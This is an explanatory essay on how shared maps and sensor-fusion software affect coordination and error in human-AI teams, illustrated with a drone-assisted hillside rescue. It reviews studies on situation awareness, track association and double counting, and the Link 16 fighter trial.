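# How shared perception between human and AI teammates affects coordination and error

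## What a shared picture is, and what it means for a team to share one

A common operational picture is a single display of relevant information, usually a map, that is kept current and used by several people or units at once. Armed forces, disaster agencies and rescue teams use these displays so that people who cannot see each other or the same ground can still act on the same account of what is there. Software now often fills in part of the map from sensor data, so its users share the picture with a machine as well as with each other.

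In a hypothetical search, two rescuers look for lost walkers on a hillside while a drone flies ahead of them. Software on the drone looks for people in the camera images and marks each one it finds on a map, which both rescuers carry on a tablet. The software misses 10% of the people who are present, and so does each rescuer when searching alone without the map. (These rates are invented, and they are equal so that no team member is obviously less reliable than the others.) If a hundred people were lost on the hillside, the map would show about ninety of them and either rescuer would find about ninety, though not necessarily the same ninety.

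### The display and its definitions

"Common operational picture" is a military term. Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003) quotes the US Defense Department's official definition as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command". McNeese, Pfaff and colleagues, in *Multiple Vantage Points of the Common Operational Picture*, trace the idea, which is older than the name, to the large group displays of command posts such as NORAD's, the North American air-defence headquarters, where one screen brought together the work of separate individuals. S.C. Collective (2017), a pen name for a group of Australian defence writers, traces it back further, to the plotting tables of the Second World War, and complains that icons on a digital map are not much of an advance on them.

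Civilian users adopted the idea for emergencies. McNeese and colleagues describe humanitarian agencies that combine maps of terrain, population, disease and crops so that organisations from different countries can agree on who will do what. A US homeland-security definition, reproduced in IT Law Wiki's *Common Operational Picture*, describes a continuously updated overview of an incident, compiled from data that different agencies' systems share. It leaves out the identical display.

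Most of the disagreement over what a shared picture is concerns the word "identical". S.C. Collective point out that the crew of a single jet do not have identical displays, so it is odd to want them across whole commands. Major Vaughn Fox of the US Marine Corps had earlier proposed an alternative in *Building Situational Awareness in Joint and Combined Operations* (1999), in which everyone draws on the same information in shared databases and each user filters it into a view that suits the job. According to Nextgov, the Defense Department was moving towards "user-defined" pictures by 2003, so that everybody would understand what was happening rather than see the same view. Both meanings are still in use. The *COP* entry in Militerm, the Estonian military's terminology database, lists the single identical display alongside a picture "tailored to the user's requirements", with only the underlying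 data in common.

### What the display is for

A display is useful for what people learn by looking at it, which is usually called situation awareness. The definition most researchers use comes from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review for the US Air Force's research arm, describes its three levels: perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A rescuer who notices a marker beside the stream has the first level. She reaches the second when she realises that the marker has not moved for twenty minutes and that the walker is probably hurt. She reaches the third when she works out that the stream will reach him before dark, and so learns that she needs to hurry.

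Endsley's framework distinguishes team situation awareness from shared situation awareness. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness that their own job requires. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the matters their jobs have in common. Suppose that only one of the rescuers carries the medical kit. If she does not know that the walker is hurt, team awareness is deficient, even if her partner knows. She does not need to know how much battery his radio has left, unless the radio is about to die and cut them off from each other. But both rescuers need the same knowledge of which parts of the hillside they have already searched.

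People build this awareness from both the display and their mental model, which is their understanding of how a task, a machine or a teammate works. The mental model may stay the same for years, while awareness changes by the minute. The rescuer's belief that the drone is now over the quarry is part of her awareness of the situation, and her belief that its detector does badly under trees is part of her mental model of the drone. Two people with different mental models may well interpret the same facts differently.

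Common ground is what partners know that they both know. The term comes from research on conversation. The National Academies treat it as another name for shared awareness, and add that some researchers have found it hard to apply and have few ways to measure it. The two are worth distinguishing, though, because partners can have the same awareness without knowing that they do. If each rescuer privately decides that the wood on the east slope needs a search on foot, their awareness matches, but neither knows that the other has reached the same decision, so both set off for the wood and nobody goes to the quarry. A short radio message could have prevented this, even if it told neither of them anything new about the hillside.

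### Same data, same display, same conclusion

When people say that a team "has the same picture", they may mean that its members have the same data, see the same display, or have drawn the same conclusion. Members can have the same data but see different displays, or see the same display but draw different conclusions.

The drone sends its flight path and detections to a store that both rescuers' tablets can read. One rescuer has the flight path switched on, but her partner has switched it off to keep his screen clear. Both see a wood with no markers in it, but only she can tell that the drone has flown over it. He can't tell whether it has got there yet. They have the same data but different displays, which is a drawback of the filtering that Fox recommends.

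Now he switches the flight path on. The two rescuers' data and displays match exactly, and both can see that the drone crossed the wood and marked nobody. He concludes that the wood is empty and crosses it off the list, while she concludes that it is probably empty and keeps it on. They disagree about what the blank patch on the map means.

She is right. Suppose that before the flight there was an even chance that one walker was in the wood, and that the detector never marks a person who is not there. Out of 200 such woods, 100 would hold a walker. At its miss rate, the drone would leave 10 of those unmarked, along with the 100 empty woods. So 10 of the 110 unmarked woods, or about 9%, would still hold a walker. That justifies searching elsewhere first, but the chance is still much too high to rule the wood out.

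More data of the same kind would not settle this, because he already has everything the drone found. He lacks a correct mental model of the detector, and the map doesn't give him one. (Whether it should depends partly on how sensors and software put the picture together.) If she had told him over the radio that the drone had crossed the wood but that the wood still needed to be searched on foot, he could have drawn the right conclusion without looking at his tablet.

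There is a little evidence that background knowledge of this sort matters in real teams. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, followed 17 people, nearly all of them military, through a rescue training exercise. They found higher shared awareness in pairs where both people had earlier experience of such operations. Only three of the 17 had any, so at most three of the 136 possible pairs shared it, which is too few to rely on.

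### Stopping the simulation to ask

The exercise is more useful for showing how researchers measure awareness. The usual method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised. Experimenters pause a simulation at moments the participants cannot predict and blank the displays. The participants answer questions about the situation at that moment, without conferring, and the simulation resumes. The experimenters compare the answers with the actual state of the simulation, which they can know.

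Saner and colleagues stopped each of five scenarios three times and asked seven questions at each stop, including how many rescue incidents were under way, who was coordinating each one and how badly hurt the missing people were. The organisers of the exercise recorded the correct answers. Researchers still use this method with teams that include software. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), an experiment with a target-finding game, asked participants every minute where they and their artificial teammate were on the map and how much health each had left, for a total of 48 questions per person.

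Scoring one person is fairly simple, but the scoring must account for false reports, such as a participant describing four incidents when there are only three. When Saner and colleagues corrected for errors in the number of incidents, the average individual score fell from 0.27 to 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. The score for pairs fell from 0.60 to 0.40.

Scoring a pair is harder because we have to find out both whether the members are right and whether they agree. Suppose the walker is in the wood and both rescuers must say where she is.

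| The two answers | Right answers | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Both say the wood | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| One says the wood, the other the quarry | 1 of 2 | No |
| One says the quarry, the other the stream | 0 of 2 | No |
| Both say the quarry | 0 of 2 | Yes |

Neither accuracy nor agreement alone distinguishes all the rows, because the last two get the same score for accuracy and the first and last both get full marks for agreement. On the hillside, rescuers who name different places will discover the conflict as soon as they compare notes, but two who both say the quarry will go there, and nothing in their conversation will give them a reason to stop.

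Saner and colleagues considered awareness truly shared only when it is also accurate. They scored each pair by comparing how much each person got right, using one minus the ratio of the difference between the two scores to their sum. Suppose a question covers four incidents, and one person answers correctly about only the first two and the other about only the last two. Each scores 0.5, so the pair receives a perfect 1 for similarity on that question, although they disagree about every incident. Saner and colleagues acknowledge that their formula cannot separate agreement between two people from their agreement with the truth.

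Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen (2023), in *Accuracy and Similarity of Team Situation Awareness in Simulated Air Combat*, raise a related objection, that the ordinary use of SAGAT for teams counts the overlap of correct answers and so discards whatever the wrong answers might reveal. They scored accuracy and similarity separately for 16 F/A-18 pilots, flying in groups of four, over 58 simulated engagements. Both were higher in successful engagements. On a scale from 1 to 3, accuracy in projecting what would happen next averaged 2.51 in successes and 1.88 in failures, and similarity averaged 2.43 and 1.87.

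Those gaps are large, but the measure is subjective. The pilots rated their own awareness in a debrief, with the true positions replayed in front of them, rather than during a freeze in the simulation. The scale asked whether an error had harmed their decisions, so knowing the outcome could affect the score. Accuracy and similarity also rose and fell almost together, so the data cannot show what similarity contributes by itself. Mansikka and colleagues leave open whether it is worse for a team to be wrong in the same way or in different ways.

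### Does everyone need the same awareness?

All of this treats awareness as something in a person's head, which a researcher can sample by taking the screens away. A rival school places awareness in the whole working system of people and tools, as Stanton, Stewart and colleagues proposed in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006). In their account, each part holds its own view, which may differ greatly from the others but still be compatible with them. They argued that because the parts have different purposes, we should not always hope for shared awareness, or even want it. Paul Salmon, Stanton and others later raised the same doubt in *Is it really better to share*.

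On this account, the map and the drone also hold some of the team's awareness. The drone's software stores the flight path and a confidence value for each detection, and no rescuer needs to memorise these as long as she can look them up in time. Awareness depends on how members exchange information. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, explain that members pass on only the information their neighbours can use and interpret, which the theory calls "transactive" awareness. They think the approach suits teams of people and AI systems particularly well because it already treats artefacts as part of the team. It also casts doubt on the freeze-and-question test, because a rescuer who never memorises the flight path, since she can find it with one tap, scores zero when the screen goes blank.

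The two schools differ less than their slogans suggest, since neither sees much use for a single identical display. Endsley's definition requires teammates' knowledge to match only where their jobs overlap. The National Academies, who follow her, recommend displays tailored to each role, with filters that let people look in on a teammate's view when they need it.

The two views disagree about whether teammates must understand the items they share in the same way. Endsley's view predicts that a team will coordinate badly whenever members differ on something that both their jobs depend on. The practical advice is to list what each member's decisions require, find the items that appear on more than one list, and make sure everyone understands those items alike. For the rescuers, that would include what a blank patch of map means. The distributed view predicts that performance depends on whether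 the right item reaches the right member at the right moment. On this view, whoever directs the drone could understand the wood as "fly it again, lower" and the searcher on foot could understand it as "walk it before dark", provided that their actions fit together, and sharing more than this requires would add clutter.

So far, more evidence supports Endsley's side, but it doesn't rule out the other. The National Academies cite four studies in which shared awareness predicted how well a team performed, and *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming*, a 2025 review, still bases its account of human-AI teams on her definition. But researchers who measure shared awareness choose questions that they think everyone should be able to answer, so they are likely to count even compatible differences between teammates as failures.

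One result from the rescue exercise fits poorly with the idea that a central hub produces a common understanding. Saner and colleagues expected the highest shared awareness among people close to the joint cell, whose job was to know about every incident and direct the whole effort. But over the exercise as a whole, pairs outside the cell matched each other better. The researchers suspect that information travelled directly between the branches, bypassing the hub. A follower of Stanton might answer that people with different jobs should understand the situation differently. Neither interpretation is safe, because the formula used can give a perfect score to two people who agree on nothing.

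## How sensors and software build the picture, and where errors enter

In the hillside example, the marker beside the stream starts as a patch of pixels in one of the drone's camera images. Software then has to detect a person in the patch, match the detection with earlier ones, combine it with reports from other sensors, give the person an identity, send the result over a radio link and draw it on the tablet. Each step can go wrong, and most of the resulting errors look like ordinary markers or gaps on the map.

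### From pixels to a track

A detector scores each part of the image for how closely it resembles a person and reports the parts that score above a threshold. If the threshold is high, it misses a walker lying half under a bush, and if it is low, it reports a tree stump as a walker. No setting removes both errors, so someone has to choose between them. In a rescue, a few wasted trips to tree stumps usually do less harm than missing a person.

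A single detection gives an object's position at one moment. To show movement, the software keeps a track, a record of one object's position, speed and identity over time. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and correcting. If the track puts a walker 10 m along a path, moving at 1 m per second, the filter predicts that she will be at 12 m two seconds later. If the new detection then puts her at 14 m, and the prediction and the detection are equally uncertain, the filter averages them to 13 m and raises its estimate of her speed. The filter also keeps a variance, which is the expected square of the error, so a variance of 4 square metres means a typical error of 2 m. The variance grows with each prediction and shrinks with each detection.

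All of this assumes that the new detection belongs to the same walker. Suppose the drone is following two walkers, and a rescuer has labelled one of the tracks "diabetic". The two meet behind some trees, out of the camera's view, and both turn back the way they came. The filter predicted that each would carry on in the same direction, so when they reappear, the software gives each walker the other's track, an error called an identity swap. The map still shows two markers in the right places, but a rescuer with insulin would walk to the wrong person.

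Software can also misclassify an object from the start, for example by marking a rescuer as a lost walker. Wrong identities on shared displays have led armed forces to fire on their own side.

### Matching reports from several sensors

When a second drone joins the search, the software must also work out which of the second drone's detections are people the first has already found. Most current research on this problem concerns cars that share what their sensors pick up, which engineers call cooperative perception. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The software first converts all tracks to the same coordinates and the same moment (alignment), then groups the tracks that seem to belong to the same object (association), and finally merges each group into one track (fusion).

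Association, the matching of tracks from different sensors, causes many of the errors. Suppose two walkers stand on a path, at 0 m and 4 m, and the first drone places both correctly. The second drone's satellite positioning is off by 3 m, so it reports them at 3 m and 7 m. A simple program pairs the closest tracks first and does not pair any that are more than 5 m apart. It merges the first drone's 4 m track with the second drone's 3 m track, which is only 1 m away. The remaining tracks, at 0 m and 7 m, are too far apart to pair, so the map shows three people instead of two. A program that minimized the total distance between paired tracks would have matched them correctly, but it would have needed more computing.

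Mohammadisarab and colleagues used a closest-first method in more than 1,000 simulations of a four-lane highway. Sharing data helped a lot. With accurate sensors and positions, a car could locate over 88% of vehicles up to 300 m away when only 30% of vehicles were sharing, and over 97% when half were. But the software also produced ghost objects, defined as displayed objects with no matching real vehicle, or none within 5 m. Ghosts appeared even under the most accurate conditions tested, and they were most common close to the car, where a driver or driving program has the least time to tell them from real vehicles. One cause was leftover tracks like the one in the example above.

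When the researchers raised the typical error in satellite positioning from 0.5 m to 2 m, the share of vehicles found fell by only about 2%, but the number of ghosts rose markedly. A developer who checked only how many real vehicles the system found would hardly notice a difference. Positions near the car also became less accurate as more vehicles shared data. Positioning errors are common outside simulations too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks*, a survey of the field, point out that tunnels and tall buildings block or reflect satellite signals, and a steep valley can do the same.

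### What machines send each other

Instead of finished tracks, the two drones could send each other their camera images, or the learned features that a neural network computes on the way from an image to a list of objects. These features are large arrays of numbers that represent patterns in the scene. *Fleets Need a Context Plane* (Liu and Wu, 2026) shows how much the choice matters by giving data sizes for a group of five drones.

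| What one drone sends another | Size per frame | What a person can read in it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 5.4 MB | The scene itself | Too much data for most radio links |
| Learned features | 655 KB | Nothing directly | The receiver needs compatible software |
| Detections | About 1 KB | What is where | Whatever the sender's detector missed is gone |
| Tracks | 0.24 KB | What is where, and where it is going | The sender's matching errors come with them |

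At ten frames a second, sending images would take 54 MB per second and sending tracks would take 2.4 KB per second. Data rates vary a lot between systems. *From Features to Reference Points* (2025) reports a peak of 200 MB per second for one system that shares features between cars, and at most 141 KB per second for its own method, which sends the positions of objects and a few of their attributes.

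Besides being small, lists of objects work between machines of different makes, according to *SimBEV2X* (2026), whereas drones or cars that share features must all use the same feature-extracting network, or accuracy drops sharply. People can also read the lists, so *SparseCoop* (2025) describes cooperation through final detections as "more interpretable".

The drawback is that a list contains only what the sender was sure enough to report. If each drone sees a different half of a walker through the branches, and neither half scores above the threshold, both drones send empty lists and the merged list is empty too. Pooling their images might have provided enough information to detect the walker. *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) found this effect outside simulation. On its testbed, pooling raw data scored nearly 1.7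 times as high as merging lists at detecting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Detections of small, half-hidden people were often lost permanently once each sensor's own detector had failed.

Sharing features is a compromise that works fairly well for accuracy. In Liu and Wu's tests, it raised a drone's average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false ones) from 0.185 to 0.371. Sending a tenth of the data lowered the higher score by only 0.02. These results come from 80 frames and a single model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other fleets. If the team includes people, the drones still have to turn the features into markers at the end, and a marker made from five drones' pooled features has no single source that a rescuer could name or check.

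### When the messages arrive late

A track that was accurate when the drone sent it can be wrong by the time it reaches the tablet. The tablet shows a five-minute-old marker the same way as a one-second-old one, but after five minutes a walker moving at 1 m per second could be anywhere within 300 m of her marker, an area of about 28 hectares.

Late or inaccurate shared data can make a car drive worse than it would alone. In *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four cooperative systems in which simulated cars drove with help from roadside sensors. With good communication, all four drove better than a car on its own, which scored 69.1 out of 100. When the researchers delayed the messages by half a second to a second, the best system, which shares features, fell from 81.0 to 65.1. In a separate test, they shifted the sender's reported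 position by up to 0.6 m and rotated it by up to 0.6 degrees, and two more systems fell below the lone car. Only the system that merged lists of objects stayed above it in both tests.

These comparisons rest on few drives. The collision rates are all multiples of one nineteenth, which suggests 19 routes, so the gap between the lone car's 36.8% and the worst systems' 42.1% is probably a single route. The effect of delay is clearer in the individual perception errors. Guo and colleagues counted the cases in which shared data made a car lose an object that its own sensors had found. On routes that ended in a crash or another violation, the system that pooled raw data made an average of 2.8 such errors under normal conditions and 21.7 with delayed messages. The list system almost never lost an object this way, but it produced more false ones, 47.8 against 13.5. Some of these were probably moving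 cars that appeared twice because late messages placed them at their old positions.

Isaac Porche and Bradley Wilson of RAND simulated tens of thousands of battles for *The Impact of Network Performance on Warfighter Effectiveness* (2006) and found that message delay changed a military force's effectiveness by as much as 50% in one scenario. They cautioned that such simulations still needed validation.

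### Counting one sighting twice

Sharing also creates an error that makes the picture look more accurate than it is. Suppose the drone sights a walker once and estimates how far along the path he is, with an error variance of 4. It sends the report to a rescuer's tablet and to the base camp, where software forwards it to the tablet as the camp's own. The tablet now holds two reports of variance 4, which agree perfectly because they are copies of the same report.

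If two reports have independent errors, the best way to fuse them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

x = P (x₁/P₁ + x₂/P₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the reported positions, P₁ and P₂ are their variances, and x and P are the fused position and its variance. When both variances are 4, 1/P is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P is 2. The tablet now shows a typical error of 1.4 m instead of 2 m, although nobody has looked at the walker again. Ten copies of the report would reduce the variance to 0.4.

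Double counting doesn't move the marker, but the more often a network repeats an old sighting, the less a new one can correct it. Suppose a second drone, working independently, reports the walker 6 m farther up the path, also with a variance of 4. The two sightings deserve equal weight, so the marker should move 3 m. After the double count, the new sighting gets only a third of the weight, and the marker moves 2 m. With ten copies of the old sighting, it would move about half a metre.

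This mistake is easy to make. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists several situations in which engineers don't know how much the errors in two estimates overlap. These include fusing tracks from separate filters, passing estimates around a decentralised network, and reusing an old map.

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a rule for such cases, covariance intersection. (Covariance extends variance to several quantities at once, such as distance east and distance north.) The rule gives the two reports weights that add up to one:

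1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P (w x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) x₂/P₂)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that makes P smallest. If both variances are 4, then 1/P = w/4 + (1 − w)/4 = 1/4 for any w, so P stays at 4. Because the weights w and 1 − w add up to 1, combining two copies of the same report gives the same result as using one.

Covariance intersection overstates the uncertainty when the reports really are independent. Suppose the second report comes from the other drone's own sighting. If the errors have correlation r, the average of the two positions has a true variance of 2(1 + r), which is 2 for independent errors and 4 for identical ones. Covariance intersection gives 4 in both cases. With w at one half, it puts the marker in the same place as the ordinary formula but gives twice the variance, so the rescuers would have to search a circle of twice the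 area. With ten independent sightings of equal quality, it would still give a variance of 4, when the correct value is 0.4. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, describes the gap as "the price of not knowing the correlation".

Covariance intersection benefits from a second report when each report is more accurate in a different respect. Suppose one drone's estimate has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other's has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction, which is far below 9 but twice the 0.9 that independent reports would justify. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) proposes a less cautious rule and gives an example in which covariance intersection greatly overstates the error.

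*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that covariance intersection is guaranteed not to overstate precision only if neither incoming report understates its own error. If the base camp has already fused the sighting with itself and sends out a variance of 2, the tablet will use the more precise report and show 2. Covariance intersection also doesn't help with matching. Mohammadisarab and colleagues used it in their simulations and still got ghosts, because it merges tracks only after the software has matched them.

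A more direct solution is to attach a record of the original sighting to each report. The tablet could then identify the base camp's report as a copy and drop it, while still making full use of a second drone's independent look.

### What a marker leaves out

By the time the walker appears on the tablet, the software has had a detection score, a variance, a source and a time for her. A plain marker shows only her position and perhaps what kind of object she is. A detection that barely passed the threshold looks the same as a near-certain one, and a forwarded copy looks like a second witness. (How best to show confidence is a large subject of its own.)

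The map leaves out even more about the areas it shows as blank. The blank wood's 9% chance of holding a walker depends on the drone missing only 10% of people. In a second wood, with thicker trees, it might miss 60%, and the same calculation gives 60 in 160, or about 38%. In a third, which the drone has not reached yet, the chance is still the original 50%. All three woods look the same on a map of detections, but the rescuers should treat the second almost as if nobody had searched it.

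A flight path helps if both rescuers have it switched on, but it can't show how well the drone could see along the way. Liu and Wu's design comes closer to what is needed. Each drone divides the ground into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and marks every cell as seen well, seen poorly, unseen or novel. The grid takes up 64 bytes. If it were drawn as shading under the markers, the rescuers could tell the three woods apart at a glance.

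Labeling each marker with its source and time would prevent many of the remaining errors. A rescuer who sees a marker labeled "drone 1, 14:05" at 14:10 can expect the walker to have moved. If a second marker nearby is labeled "base camp, from drone 1, 14:05", she can see that it probably shows the same sighting of the same walker. The labels would not help her catch an identity swap, because both tracks would have the correct source and a recent time.

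Software can also act on the age of data. In Liu and Wu's system, the drones exchange short status messages ten times a second. When a drone's latest message is more than 0.3 seconds old, the others treat the link as degraded, and after one second they treat the drone as detached. A rescue map could apply the same principle over minutes by fading markers as they age and widening the circles around them.

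In Liu and Wu's prototype, the status messages and the commands based on them took about 10 KB per second, compared with 105 MB of perception data, so bandwidth is no reason to leave such labels out. Liu and Wu did not test whether the labels lead to better decisions. None of the rules listed for their prototype uses the coverage grid, and the experiments involved no people. Rescuers also have limited attention, and a label on every marker could crowd the map so badly that they switch the labels off.

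Labels can be wrong, too. Liu and Wu warn that a drone that misreports its coverage could stop the others from looking at an area. On the hillside, a cell labelled "seen well" when the camera was pointing at the sky would do more damage than a blank one, because it would give the rescuers a reason to rule out the wood.

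## How a shared picture improves coordination among people

Without a shared map, a rescuer who finds an injured walker has to describe the place to her partner. She might say she is below the second waterfall, on the left as you face upstream, and he then has to find that waterfall and work out which way is upstream. With the map, she can say "the marker by the stream" and he can look at his tablet, which saves them both time.

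The map can also save her from asking for help. If he sees she has stopped beside the marker and knows that one person can't carry an injured walker, he can set off towards her before she calls. He needs a mental model of her job as well as the map, because the map shows only that she has stopped.

The map can also let each rescuer know that the other has seen the marker. This matters when a job is worth starting only if both of them turn up.

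### Less time spent describing places

McCabe (2011), in *Operator-in-the-Loop Experimentation*, measured how much a faster data link reduces talking. In 28 simulated missions, F-15E crews flew to help troops under attack, and a controller working with the troops had to direct the crews to the right target. Crews and controllers could talk and send each other images. Some missions used Link 16, a radio network that military aircraft use to exchange positions and other data, and the rest used a faster network. An image took an average of three to four minutes to arrive over Link 16 and about six seconds over the faster network.

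The exchange from first radio contact to the crew's readback of the target details took an average of 757 seconds with Link 16 and almost three minutes less (581 seconds) with the faster network. Crews used the images that arrived within 40 seconds but ignored most of those that took between 40 and 60. By the time a later image arrived, the controller had already described the scene by voice, and the scene had often changed. Once crews realised they were on the slow network, they stopped sending images and just talked.

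The benefit also depended on the terrain. In a simulated Baghdad, controllers with the faster network could send the attack briefing 7 minutes and 10 seconds sooner on average. In a simulated Afghan valley, the Link 16 teams were often the quickest. McCabe attributes this to the lack of much clutter in the valley, which meant a spoken description was usually enough. Even with the faster network, teams still built a common understanding mainly by voice.

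McCabe treats the time until the controller sent the attack briefing as the time needed to build shared awareness. But the experiment did not test whether the crew and the controller understood the situation in the same way. It therefore shows that timely images shorten the conversation, but not that they improve the resulting understanding.

### Knowing that the other person knows

Suppose a walker is stuck on a ledge and it takes two rescuers to lift him down. If both go, we can value each rescuer's next hour at 10. A rescuer who goes alone can do nothing, so that hour is worth 0. Either rescuer could instead keep searching their own side of the hill, which is worth 6 whatever the other does.

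| | He goes to the ledge | He keeps searching |
|---|---|---|
| **She goes to the ledge** | 10 for each | 0 for her, 6 for him |
| **She keeps searching** | 6 for her, 0 for him | 6 for each |

If she thinks he will go with probability p, going is worth 10p to her. She should go only if 10p is more than 6, so p must be above 0.6.

Suppose radio coverage is poor, so each tablet has only an even chance of receiving the marker for the ledge. Both happen to receive it. The rescuers now have the same data, the same display and the same (correct) belief about where the walker is. But she doesn't know whether he received the marker. He won't go to a ledge he hasn't heard of, so p is at most 0.5 and going is worth at most 5 to her, and she keeps searching. He reasons the same way, and the walker stays on the ledge.

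Even if her tablet confirmed that his had received the marker, he would stay where he was, because without a similar confirmation about her, he would still think there was only an even chance that she knew. If she realised this, she would stay too. She needs him to know that she knows, and he may then need to know that she is aware of this.

Two people have common knowledge of a fact when both know it, both know that the other knows it, both know that the other knows that, and so on without end. This requires more than both people being right about the fact, or even both having been told it.

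Nobody works through an endless list. If the rescuers are standing over one tablet, each sees the marker and sees the other looking at it, and all the further steps follow from that. A radio call that both answer has nearly the same effect. The rescuers don't need complete certainty either. If each tablet received 90% of markers, and each rescuer expected the other to go after seeing one, going would be worth 9 and both would go. A shared display can therefore provide much of the benefit of standing together, as long as its users know that it is reliable and that their partners look at it.

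Many joint tasks don't require common knowledge. If two people are searching an area and he has marked the wood as his, she can search the quarry without wondering whether he knows that she has seen the mark. Common knowledge matters most when someone would suffer for acting alone. For example, a fighter pilot might come to harm by attacking in the mistaken belief that a partner is about to attack too.

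### The Link 16 trial

In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force tested the value of a shared picture in mock combat between real aircraft. It compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, over more than 12,000 training sorties. The fights ranged from two against two to eight F-15s against sixteen opponents. In every fight, an AWACS (an aircraft with a long-range radar and controllers on board) directed the F-15s, and the opponents had only voice radio.

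The trial measured how many opponents the F-15s "shot down" for each F-15 lost:

| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

Both ratios rose by a factor of about 2.6. In the daytime fights, the F-15s lost about 32 aircraft for every 100 opponents they shot down when they had only voice, and about 12 when they also had the link.

The trial did not explain why the link helped so much, so the Pentagon asked RAND to find out. Its 2005 report starts from how slowly people can share information by voice. Controllers and pilots using a special code could pass on about three aircraft positions every ten seconds. A fight between four F-15s and four opponents involves nine aircraft, including the AWACS, so reading out every position once would take about 30 seconds. RAND assumed that a position more than ten seconds old was of little use, because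 a fast jet could be almost anywhere by then. On that assumption, most of what a pilot had heard would always be out of date. The pilot also had to turn the words into a mental picture while flying the aircraft and listening to the next report.

Link 16 can carry 128 positions a second, and it draws them on a screen in the cockpit. (It was slow in McCabe's simulations because an image is so much larger than a track.) Pilots told RAND that the screen left them more time to decide what to do, and they described four changes in how they fought:

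- They got through more fights before running low on fuel, because they found efficient lines of attack sooner.
- Wingmen could attack. With voice alone, they spent most of their effort on watching for threats and protecting the leader.
- They could move into a good position before their own radar had found the opponent.
- One F-15 could chase an opponent towards others that were waiting with their radars off.

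The last of these is most like the ledge problem, because the chasing pilot relies on the others to be in position and to know his plan.

This account is plausible, but much of it is inferred. RAND scored the pilots' awareness at 0.45 with voice and 0.91 with the link, where 1 is perfect. It calculated both scores from the amount of track data each network could deliver in one typical fight, allowing for some memory of older reports, and not by stopping a fight to question pilots. The scores for decision-making, 0.20 and 1.00, depend on whether the pilots would have had enough information to use the four tactics, not on any record of what they decided.

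RAND admits that it had no such data and relied on interviews instead. It formally interviewed two pilots with experience of Link 16, one of whom had been a key participant in the trial, and discussed its findings with four others. John Garstka, the Pentagon official who monitored the project, had co-written the statement of the theory that RAND was testing, which holds that networks make forces more effective by giving them shared awareness. RAND writes in its concluding chapter that the case study validated this theory, but in its introduction it calls the analysis "not fully conclusive because of lack of data", which I think is fairer.

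A further difficulty, which better interviews would not have removed, is that the link gave each pilot more and fresher data as well as giving all the pilots the same data. In the fight that RAND modelled, two of the four F-15s had no opponents on their own radar. With the link, their pilots could see two opponents almost live and two more that were updated with each turn of the AWACS radar. This would have helped them even if no other pilot had seen the same thing. The link also replaced speech with a picture, which is easier to take in.

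The four tactics depend to different degrees on pilots seeing the same picture. A pilot only has to be well informed to find an efficient line of attack or get into position early. Using the wingman to attack, or setting up an ambush, depends much more on what the other pilots can see. But the trial compared only teams with the link and teams without it, so we can't tell from the ratios how much of the gain came from better information for each pilot and how much from sharing the same picture. A third set of teams, in which one pilot had the link and the others had only voice, would have helped separate the two. If those teams had done nearly as well as the fully linked ones, good data for one pilot would explain most of the gain.

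The trial is therefore strong evidence that a fast data link helps fighter pilots, but much weaker evidence that seeing the *same* picture helps them.

### When partners can see each other's screens

A laboratory experiment can test sharing more directly by changing only how much of a partner's data a person can see. Bolstad and Endsley (1998), in *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays*, did this with 16 two-person teams playing an air-defence game. The air commander watched a radar screen showing unidentified aircraft approaching a base and decided which to shoot down. The intelligence officer read reports from three sensors and told the commander what each aircraft was. The commander could ask for the most urgent identifications first. Teams collected penalty points when enemy aircraft got through.

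In half of the teams, the players read each other's job descriptions before playing and had time to plan a joint strategy. In the other half, each player learned only about his or her own job. Every team then played five ten-minute rounds with the two monitors side by side, so that each player could see the other's screen, and five with a barrier between the monitors. Half of the teams started with the barrier.

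Teams that knew about both jobs collected fewer penalty points, averaging 150 per round against 218 for the others. The effect of seeing each other's screens depended on the order of the rounds. Teams that started behind the barrier did worst in those first rounds, averaging 244. Teams did better when they could see each other's screens, or when they had started with that view and then lost it. Reward points, which teams earned for shooting down enemy aircraft, did not differ significantly.

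The shared view slowed the teams down, although Bolstad and Endsley had expected it to help directly. Intelligence officers who could see the commander's screen took longer to identify aircraft, which left the commander less time to act. The fastest officers were those who had started with the view and then lost it. Bolstad and Endsley think people learned their partner's job by watching the other screen, after which it was mostly a distraction. Practice probably doesn't account for much of the difference. These teams had already played five rounds, but penalty points did not change significantly from round to round within each half of the experiment.

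Teams that started with neither the job descriptions nor the shared view never became very good, even after the barrier came down. Bolstad and Endsley suspect that these teams had already settled into poor strategies. But there were only four such teams, so a couple of weak pairs could have had a large effect on the result.

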